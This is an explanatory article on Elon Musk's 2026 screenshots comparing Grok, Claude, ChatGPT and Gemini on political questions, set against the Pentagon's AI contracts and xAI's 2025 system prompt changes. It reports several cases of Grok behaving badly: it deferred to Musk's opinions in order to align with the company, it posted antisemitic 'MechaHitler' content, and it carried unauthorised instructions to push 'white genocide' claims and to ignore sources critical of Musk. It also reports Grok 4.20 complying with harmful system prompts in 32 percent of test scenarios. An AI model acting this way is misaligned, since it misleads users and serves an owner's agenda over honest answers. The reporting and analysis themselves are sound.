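# Elon Musk's comparisons of Grok with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on political questions during the 2026 Pentagon contract dispute

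## Chatbots, the "woke AI" complaint and the Pentagon's suppliers before February 2026

In February 2026 Elon Musk posted screenshots comparing how Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, and its competitors Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answered politically charged questions. He presented Grok as the only one that answered plainly. That same month xAI agreed to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified computer systems, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in open dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its model. The complaint that chatbots are "woke" dates from early 2023, and the military contracts from the summer of 2025.

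All four chatbots run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Musk was an early investor in OpenAI and co-chaired its board when it began as a nonprofit in 2015, then left in early 2018, as the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). He incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and merged it with SpaceX, his rocket company, in 2026.

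### How a chatbot comes to have a political slant

Political slant here means a measured tendency to present one political side's arguments more often than the other's. It can be unintentional, and it can come from the text a model learns from, the people who rate its answers, the guidelines its maker writes, or the instructions the model receives before a user's question.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a language model learns during pre-training to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and it tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including biased ones. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues tried to measure the political leaning of such writing. They sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other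 language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. In the largest collection, 3.8 percent of documents leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right.

The same researchers then tested the models on 239 policy statements from European voting guides and compared their positions on eight issues with those in the text. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high, but it does not show that the text caused the models' opinions, because the researchers did not retrain a model on different text to see whether its opinions changed. The sample included none of the four chatbots in Musk's posts.

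A model fresh from pre-training makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further using human ratings, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers rank several answers to the same prompt. The company trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards. In the usual formula, if one answer has reward $a$ and another has reward $b$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is $e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{b})$. A one-point gap means raters would pick the first answer about 73 percent of the time. If raters even slightly prefer answers with one political slant, the reward reflects that preference, and training repeatedly pushes the chatbot towards it.

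Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, though on taxes they favoured the right-leaning ones. Reward models trained only on true and false statements also favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases, even after the researchers had removed explicitly political material, and the researchers could not find the cause.

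*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys and found a rather different pattern. The models matched most closely with people from the American South who had less formal education. Both samples included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The same reward model can therefore look left-leaning on paired statements and Southern on survey questions, so the evidence for blaming raters for "woke" chatbots depends on the test.

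Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's slant comes from the text it is trained on and how much from what companies do afterwards. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the pre-trained and finished chat versions of seven families of open models. The models had to choose from a few fixed answers about which of two countries had acted more justifiably in situations such as a border clash or a cyber attack. Six of the seven pre-trained versions were close to neutral. After further training, six of the seven families had shifted in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

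This test was small and concerned countries rather than parties. With only seven families, coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. But the Qwen jump is hard to attribute to training text, since the pre-trained version had learned from the same text and showed no preference. Ceron and colleagues found pre-trained models that already leaned the same way as the finished ones, and the most lopsided ratios were in the text used for later training. Both findings are probably right, in that the text supplies a lean that the company's later choices can strengthen or replace.

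Some of those choices are written down in what Anthropic calls a constitution for Claude and in comparable guidelines from OpenAI. These documents reflect their writers' ideas of a good answer. A maker might, for instance, prefer hedged answers on contested questions, meaning answers that decline to pick a side or set out more than one. But models commonly fail to follow their constitutions, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026).

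Finally, the system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It is by far the quickest thing to change because it needs no retraining. A company can rewrite it at any time without users seeing the change, so people may mistake the effect of an instruction for the character of the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) makes this point, citing xAI's repeated edits to Grok's prompt in July 2025. xAI does publish prompts for Grok. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for detecting ideological steering on the public Grok 4 prompt and a version rewritten for the study to tilt towards a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggested that the method works on real prompts as well as on short artificial ones. Because prompts can change so quickly, a chatbot's answer in a screenshot may differ from its answer a week later.

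### "Woke AI", from TruthGPT to the executive order

Critics use "woke AI" to mean AI with left-wing values built in. The complaint spread within months of ChatGPT's release. Conservatives posted examples of ChatGPT declining to give one side of arguments about climate change or gender identity. The Washington Times (2023) reported one widely shared example in which ChatGPT refused to say a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation.

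Musk at first praised ChatGPT. In the days after its release he called it "scary good" and complained that the news media were neglecting it because it was "not a far left cause". In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and said he would build an alternative called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He also argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Zahn's *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reports that experts doubted Musk was the right person to deliver neutrality. xAI eventually released Grok, which Musk pitched as the alternative to "woke AI" like Gemini and ChatGPT, according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

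The complaint became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), used striking single outputs as evidence well before Musk's posts did, and its opening examples are much like those already circulating online. One unnamed model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which resembles the slur example from 2023.

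What the order requires is narrower than its opening. It covers only what the government buys. Agency heads may procure only language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
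- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

New contracts must include these terms. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model. The neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule, because its exception for judgments that users can see lets suppliers comply fairly easily by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or similar documents. Neither principle favours a one-word answer to a contested question, and an answer that acknowledges mixed evidence, where the evidence is mixed, complies with the order.

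On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must now ask every supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those that give the model paired prompts on political topics. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. He exempted national security systems, which include classified military networks, and only encouraged agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. The order therefore did not bind the Pentagon on the systems where the dispute over Claude later arose.

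### Hegseth's speech at SpaceX

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. One paragraph combines two separate complaints. It bars the military from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it requires the military to use models free of supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and "any lawful use" language in all AI service contracts within 180 days.

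A few days later Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas, where Musk introduced him. According to the transcript in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said "responsible AI" would now mean truthful AI that the department used within the law. He said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He added the widely quoted line "Department of War AI will not be woke" and mocked "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". He also announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's AI portal later that month.

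The administration was now using "woke" in two senses. Trump's order was about what a chatbot tells its users, while Hegseth's complaint was also about what a supplier forbids its customers to do. A model could be even-handed on abortion and still come with a contract that rules out autonomous weapons. Angelo (2026) noted in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* that the administration had repeatedly condemned AI safeguards as "woke AI". Anthropic already had critics in the White House on other grounds. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had for months accused it of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution recounts in Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise*.

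### The four suppliers in mid-February 2026

By then the Pentagon had contracts with all four companies. On 14 July 2025, nine days before Trump signed his order, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which the software carries out a task in several steps instead of just answering a question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that an update had recently led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and refer to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI still unveiled a product line called Grok for Government.

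The companies had equal contracts, but Gemini was the only model available when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work meant for some three million staff, in December 2025. Accounts of when Grok was added conflict. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) put its arrival just before Christmas, although Hegseth had promised it for late January. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. But the Pentagon launched both chatbots there only on 31 August 2026, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, which the Pentagon's own news service published the next day. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* likewise describes Gemini as the first to go live and the other two as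 long-awaited additions.

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, from 19 February 2026, nonetheless lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as available on unclassified systems, with their ordinary safeguards lifted. The list may still be accurate, because the portal was not the only way to use the models. The CDAO had said in July that it was also offering commercial models through an Army workspace and several data platforms.

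Claude was the only one of the four chatbots on the Pentagon's classified networks, through Anthropic's partnership with the data-analysis contractor Palantir. Anthropic would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off unless it accepted "all lawful use", meaning any legal military use with no limits set by the supplier. One source told Axios that people on unclassified networks would mostly be making PowerPoint slides, so the standard hardly mattered there, but a company had to accept it to replace Claude on classified networks. OpenAI said that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and Google declined to comment. A senior official said one of the three other companies had already accepted the standard at any classification level, and a source familiar with the matter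 told Axios that it was xAI.

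## How xAI adjusted Grok's political answers in 2025

In the year before xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, it repeatedly changed how Grok answered political questions, mostly through the system prompt. The company said two of the changes were unauthorised. Others came soon after Musk complained on X, his social network, about a particular answer.

### The unauthorised instructions of February and May

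In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that he was glad the company let users read its prompts. When Nolan later asked Grok the same questions, its answer included "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation".

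The openness helped outsiders catch the line quickly. But one employee had been able to change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner, and in May someone got around xAI's controls again.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about baseball, HBO Max's name change and cuts to Medicaid with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company did not name the person. Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shares similar claims, but that does not show that he was involved in the change.

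xAI admitted that its code review had failed. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to hire a round-the-clock monitoring team. But it never made the altered prompt public, according to *Don't Change My View*, so the exact instruction remains unknown.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes at length one of the replies, which Grok gave to a question about a pitcher's pay. The reply described the genocide claim as "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". The instruction had made Grok raise the subject in a conversation about baseball, but had not made it endorse the claim.

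### "Politically incorrect" answers in July

In June, a user on X asked Grok about political violence, and Grok answered that more had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although the answer had cited government sources. Within three days, Musk promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training. According to Czopek, the suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. xAI has described Grok 4's training data only in broad categories, so it is unclear whether the company used any of these suggestions.

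Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) described Musk's plan as a pledge to retrain Grok, but the publicly visible change was to the system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk announced on 4 July, "We have improved @Grok significantly." Around that weekend, xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

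An earlier prompt, from May, had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune dates the July change to Monday the 7th, citing Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, but according to other accounts the new wording was in place by the 6th. Some answers shifted to the right almost immediately. One objected to policies that "promote divisive ideologies" and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

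On 8 July Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. It named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with this and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took the bot offline, and many of the posts disappeared.

The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed its own instructions, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Two months after xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for that line in the company's GitHub collection and could not find it. Willison (2025) explains in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI was updating the collection by hand.

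Willison at first suspected the two published instructions. He then added an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt update for Grok's behavior. Bicking's doubt seems fair, because an instruction to make well-substantiated claims doesn't obviously lead to praise of Hitler, and the model must already have had some tendency to produce it.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

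xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning on display included a search of X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and the answer was "Israel". Another user who asked the same question got "Palestine", after Grok had searched for its own past statements instead.

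When Willison then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and, despite the one-word limit, gave a long, hedged answer with a table of arguments for each side. The one-word answer to the original question could also vary between users.

TechCrunch found that Grok also searched for Musk's views on several other controversial topics, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Yet the system prompt did not mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended, and that Grok used Musk's views in place of its own opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

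xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt conceded that following Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder (2025) reported, and promised a fix to the underlying model. Until that fix arrived, xAI was using a prompt to suppress something that no prompt had asked for.

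### The New York Times test

People noticed these incidents because the answers were so strange. In 2025, The New York Times published an analysis of thousands of Grok's answers that looked for subtler changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the connection that software developers use, and attached the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, which effectively recreated the older behaviour. Provided the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent change in the answers came from the prompts.

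By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers "had moved to the left", according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData.

Just after the "MechaHitler" posts, an update swung Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. Grok's answers on different subjects also grew further apart politically.

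Individual answers were much easier to change:

- **Political violence.** With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, its answer was that data associated the left with more violent incidents.
- **Gender.** On 8 July Grok's answer was that there are "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July it was that there are two, and that the earlier idea was "subjective fluff".
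- **The greatest threat to Western civilisation.** Grok first named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", as New England Public Media (2025) recounts, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his regular themes.

An instruction can evidently replace a particular answer overnight. It is much less effective at moving a model's whole outlook in one direction, because words like "politically incorrect" do not specify a position on abortion or taxes. The model has to infer what they imply from patterns it learned in training, which may be why some answers moved left when Musk was complaining that Grok was too "woke". eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who told the Times, "It's not that easy to control." He pointed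 out that Grok was still criticising Musk every day.

The test replayed old prompts, so it could not show the effects of any retraining between those dates. If the reporters relied on the prompts that xAI had published, their reconstruction also had the gaps that Willison found.

### xAI's case for the changes

Musk argued in his defence that Grok had inherited a left-wing slant and that xAI was correcting it. When the psychologist and commentator Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers, Musk replied that xAI had trained Grok on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported. Some evidence supported him. Ceron and colleagues had found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they examined, although none was Grok's. The Times itself noted that studies find most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left.

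xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests, describes an effort to reduce "soft bias", in which an answer presents one side more favourably even where the facts are the same. xAI's internal test used paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another language model compared the two answers and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias and 1 for significant bias.

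Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Biased pairs scored either 0.5 or 1, so the share showing at least some bias was between 36 percent, if they all scored 1, and 72 percent, if they all scored 0.5. xAI reported that adding the system prompt sharply reduced political bias, but it published no score without the prompt and no scores for competitors, and it did not say which side the answers favoured. Another weakness of the scoring is that two honest answers may differ in tone when the evidence is lopsided.

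The Times' results cast some doubt on this defence. According to The Decoder, a version of Grok for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions answered the same 41 questions much more neutrally, with answers similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. That suggests the prompts were adding slant to Grok instead of removing it. The comparison is not conclusive, because if ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, as the other studies found, a Grok that resembled them might well lean left too.

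Musk's way of choosing what to fix is harder to defend, because he picked out individual answers he disliked, including one that cited government data. Changing Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilisation from misinformation to low fertility replaced one opinion with Musk's own.

### The published prompt and the missing one

The published Grok 4 prompt, which *Don't Change My View* reprints, still contained the line about politically incorrect claims. When a subjective political question tried to force a certain format or a partisan response, the prompt also allowed Grok to "ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and look for a truthful answer that takes no party's side. Grok could therefore set aside a user's demand for a yes or a no, much as it had with Willison's reworded question. Because this was optional, the one-word answers that Musk promoted in February 2026 would not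 strictly have broken the prompt, though it hardly encouraged them.

xAI's published material does not show whether the line was still in force by then. According to xAI's GitHub page in September 2026, its prompt collection was last updated on 18 November 2025, about three months before the public beta of Grok 4.20, the version in Musk's posts. An unofficial collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists a prompt for "Grok 4.2", but that does not prove what xAI was running in February.

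xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported that the model followed system prompts more closely, including harmful ones. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32 percent of test scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. A model that complies more readily with harmful instructions is probably easier to steer politically as well. The card has no test of political bias, and it omits the section on publishing system prompts that appeared in the Grok 4 card. That omission matters more for this model than it would have for its predecessors, because this model follows its system prompt more closely.

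## Musk's posts comparing the four chatbots, February 2026

On 17 February 2026, Musk posted screenshots on X comparing how Grok 4.20, then a new beta, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered whether America is on stolen land. "Grok 4.20 is BASED," he wrote, using internet slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions. He said Grok was the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" on the question and called the others "weak sauce". He also shared a second comparison, on whether President Trump is racist.

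### Four answers about stolen land

The question was "Is the US on stolen land?", according to AllMind's *Musk praises Grok for denying US is on stolen land*, which copies an item from the news app Inshorts. No account of the post mentions an instruction to answer yes or no, so the chatbots were apparently free to answer at any length.

*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026, Fox News) summarizes the answers: Grok's was "No", ChatGPT's "short answer" was "yes", Claude's was "ultimately" yes, and Gemini's was that the matter is "complex". *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land* (Landymore, in the technology site Futurism) quotes more of the text, which makes Grok look less blunt.

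Grok's reply began, "No, the United States is not simply 'on stolen land'." Someone who thinks that settlers stole half the country and bought the other half could agree with that sentence. The reply then called the phrase a slogan that "oversimplifies thousands of years of human history", and listed treaties, warfare, migration and "demographic collapse" among the complications. Apart from the opening "No", Grok's full answer was much like Gemini's, which also said that the matter is complicated.

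ChatGPT's answer had the same structure but began with yes instead of no, on the grounds that the country had acquired "much of the land" through "conquest, coercion, broken treaties, or forced removal". "Much of" is also a qualification, but it is clearer than "not simply" because a reader can tell what the sentence asserts and check it.

Musk's claim that only Grok didn't equivocate was wrong. His own screenshots show that at least two of the four chatbots gave direct answers, and that those answers conflicted.

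Claude may have been a third. Landymore writes that Claude 4.6 treated this as a "contested question" and presented the case for both yes and no, while Miller writes that it ended on yes. Both can be accurate if Claude set out the two sides and then chose one, as Miller's word "ultimately" suggests. One X user, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*, called Claude's response the "most factual and balanced" of the four and compared Grok's to an American Redditor looking for a fight. The user's comment fits Landymore's description a little better, but a balanced answer can still reach a conclusion. Neither journalist quotes Claude's closing lines, so it is unclear whether the "yes" covered the whole question or only part of it, such as whether settlers used force.

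### Before or after the Pentagon deal

IBTimes UK reproduces Musk's post, dated 17 February, a Tuesday, and two replies from the same day. Landymore says Musk posted on "Wednesday", perhaps because of time zones, since a post late on Tuesday evening in California would appear on Wednesday in New York. Miller's article, which Fox published on Monday 2 March, dates the post to "last week", which is about a week too late.

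Musk's "stolen land" post came six days before news broke, on 23 February, that xAI had agreed to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified systems, and two days before Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. A reader who relied on Fox's incorrect date would think Musk was boasting about a chatbot the military had just accepted.

xAI may already have been negotiating by the 17th, or may even have agreed terms in private, and a reputation for being "non-woke" could hardly have hurt with Hegseth. But the post doesn't mention the Pentagon, and the release of a new model is enough to explain it.

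Miller also describes a comparison about whether Trump was right to strike Iran. It must have come after the deal, because the strikes began on 28 February. The separate Trump comparison is harder to date.

### Is Donald Trump racist?

In this second comparison, someone asked the four chatbots to answer yes or no to whether Trump is "racist". According to Miller, Grok answered "No". Gemini replied that the answer is not as simple as yes or no, and Claude and ChatGPT also declined to choose, saying the issue is more nuanced. Musk's description of the chatbots was correct in this case, since only Grok answered yes or no.

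Miller calls it a post "shared by Musk", which suggests that someone else made it, but doesn't name that person or give a date. According to the article, such posts had been circulating "over the past week", but its dating of the "stolen land" post is a reason not to rely on that. If the screenshots showed Grok 4.20, Musk probably shared them between mid-February and 2 March, which could be before or after the deal.

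The question was topical because, in the first week of February, Trump had posted a video that put the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on apes. Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026) reports that the White House blamed a staff member for the post, which later disappeared. On the evening of Friday, February 6, Trump told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake."

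Whether Trump is racist depends partly on whether the word describes what a person says and does or what he believes. On Opper, a website where several AI models vote on the same question, one answer arguing for "yes" cites the Justice Department's 1970s lawsuit accusing Trump and his father of housing discrimination against Black tenants, which they settled without admitting guilt. It also cites his promotion of the false theory that Obama was not born in America and his description of Mexican immigrants as rapists in 2015. His defenders point to low unemployment and his personal relationships, and Trump has long called himself the least racist person anyone could meet. None of that disproves the record of what he said, but any judgement about his beliefs has to be inferred from that record. A reader given only a one-word answer can't tell which definition it uses.

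Claude Opus 4.6 voted "Yes" on Opper, citing "substantial documented evidence" of racist behaviour and rhetoric. If the screenshots showed the same model, it declined to answer there but took a side on Opper. A critic of "woke AI" could fairly suspect that the hedged answer had concealed a lean to the left. Alternatively, the voting format may have pushed Claude to give a verdict it would not otherwise have given. The two answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

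AIgazine describes another viral comparison in the same format, which asked the four chatbots whether they would allow "biological males" to compete in women's sports and told them to "Answer only with: YES or NO." Grok answered "NO", and the others gave explanations instead. A prompt like this tests whether a chatbot follows formatting instructions as well as its political opinions. Grok followed the instruction, though xAI's prompt for Grok 4 had not required it to.

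### Where the land question came from

The wording of the land question comes from a protest slogan, "No one is illegal on stolen land". Cloaking Inequity's *We didn’t kill enough Indians* (2025) describes the slogan on signs, in chants at marches and on murals "from Oakland to Oklahoma". People protesting deportations use it to argue that a country that took its land by force has no right to call migrants illegal.

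The singer Billie Eilish brought the line to a much larger audience at the Grammy Awards on 1 February 2026, in protest at immigration raids and killings. The environmental news site Grist reports that critics pointed out that her Los Angeles home stands on Tongva land, and that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked a Netflix executive at a Senate hearing whether they were at that moment on stolen land. Grist also reports that Richard Epstein and Max Raskin then wrote a Washington Post opinion piece headlined "No, Billie Eilish, Americans are not thieves on stolen land".

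By the time Musk posted his screenshots, many Americans would have taken "yes" as support for the protesters and "no" as support for the deportations. But the slogan combines a historical claim, that Americans took the land wrongfully, with a political conclusion, that their government therefore can't decide who may live on it. A person can accept the historical claim and reject the conclusion. Much of the argument over the chatbots' answers comes from treating the two as a single claim.

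### How the United States acquired the land

The United States bought some of its territory from European powers, most famously Louisiana from France in 1803. Such purchases gave it only the other government's claim to the land. It still had to deal with the Native nations living there, which it did through some 370 ratified treaties, war, and forced removals such as the Trail of Tears, in which thousands of Cherokee died.

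A treaty can be a fair sale, and some native nations sold land willingly, but others signed under threat. Grist gives the example of Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, who pressed the region's tribes to give up their land in 1854 and 1855. He warned the Yakama chief Kamiakin that if he refused, "you will walk in blood knee-deep." In Minnesota, the federal government withheld rations it had promised in exchange for earlier land and let settlers break existing treaties. In 1851 the Dakota ceded 35 million acres, nearly all of the southern half of what is now Minnesota. War followed, and then nearly all Indigenous people were expelled from Minnesota.

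Congress put much of this land to public use. Grist reports that under the Morrill Act of 1862, Congress used nearly 11 million acres taken from more than 250 tribes to fund 52 universities.

American courts have considered the matter since the early nineteenth century. In Johnson v. M'Intosh (1823), the Supreme Court held that native nations had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote, "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." The ruling made American property titles secure, and the Court openly acknowledged that they rested on conquest.

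The Court later distinguished between land that Congress had formally recognised as a tribe's property and land that a tribe had always lived on without that recognition. In Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States (1955), it held that the government owed an Alaskan group nothing for timber from the group's ancestral land, because Congress had never recognised the group's ownership.

The Sioux had such recognition. An 1868 treaty guaranteed them the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, and required the signatures of three-quarters of adult Sioux men to give up any of the land. After prospectors found gold there, Congress threatened to end the food rations the Sioux depended on. Congress took the hills in 1877, although its negotiators had obtained signatures from only about a tenth of the men.

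In United States v. Sioux Nation (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this was a taking of property for which the Constitution required payment. It quoted a lower court, which had called it a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". The award was $17.1 million plus a century of interest, over $100 million in all. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the fund has since grown to well over $1 billion.

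The Court did not order the return of the Black Hills, and it has been reluctant to reopen old transfers. In City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation (2005), it held that the Oneida could not regain sovereignty over former reservation land in New York by buying it back about two centuries later. But in McGirt v. Oklahoma (2020), it ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never dissolved it.

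In these cases, the courts uphold present ownership almost everywhere but treat some of the original takings as wrongs the government must pay for. "Stolen land" is not a legal category in any of the cases.

### The case for "no"

The best argument for "no" concerns who owns the land today. *Land Acknowledgments Are Ridiculous Collectivist Nonsense*, a Substack essay, rejects the argument that Indigenous groups must still own most of the modern country because people remain the owners of property wrongfully taken from them. The essay doubts that this claim holds in this simple form, since nobody can return the land to the people who lost it. Epstein and Raskin add that later buyers acted in good faith. They argue that undoing the past would cost trillions of dollars and unsettle every home mortgage.

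Another argument is that not all of the land was stolen. Amuse on X's *The Myth of Stolen Land and the Erasure of Indigenous Agency* objects that the slogan ignores treaties, compensation and the lawful succession of governments. A commission that Congress set up in 1946 did award tribes roughly $800 million in compensation over the next three decades, though it could award only money, not land.

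Grok's reply relied more on the argument that conquest was universal. "Every square inch of habitable land on Earth has changed hands," it read, and much of that happened long before 1492. The Algemeiner's *What Those Who Accept the ‘Stolen Land’ Myth Don’t Understand* (2022) makes this case more fully, arguing that tribes fought and dispossessed one another, so some land sacred to one tribe was once sacred to another. It also argues that the view that conquest is immoral became widely accepted only in the late twentieth century, which would make it unfair to judge earlier settlers by it.

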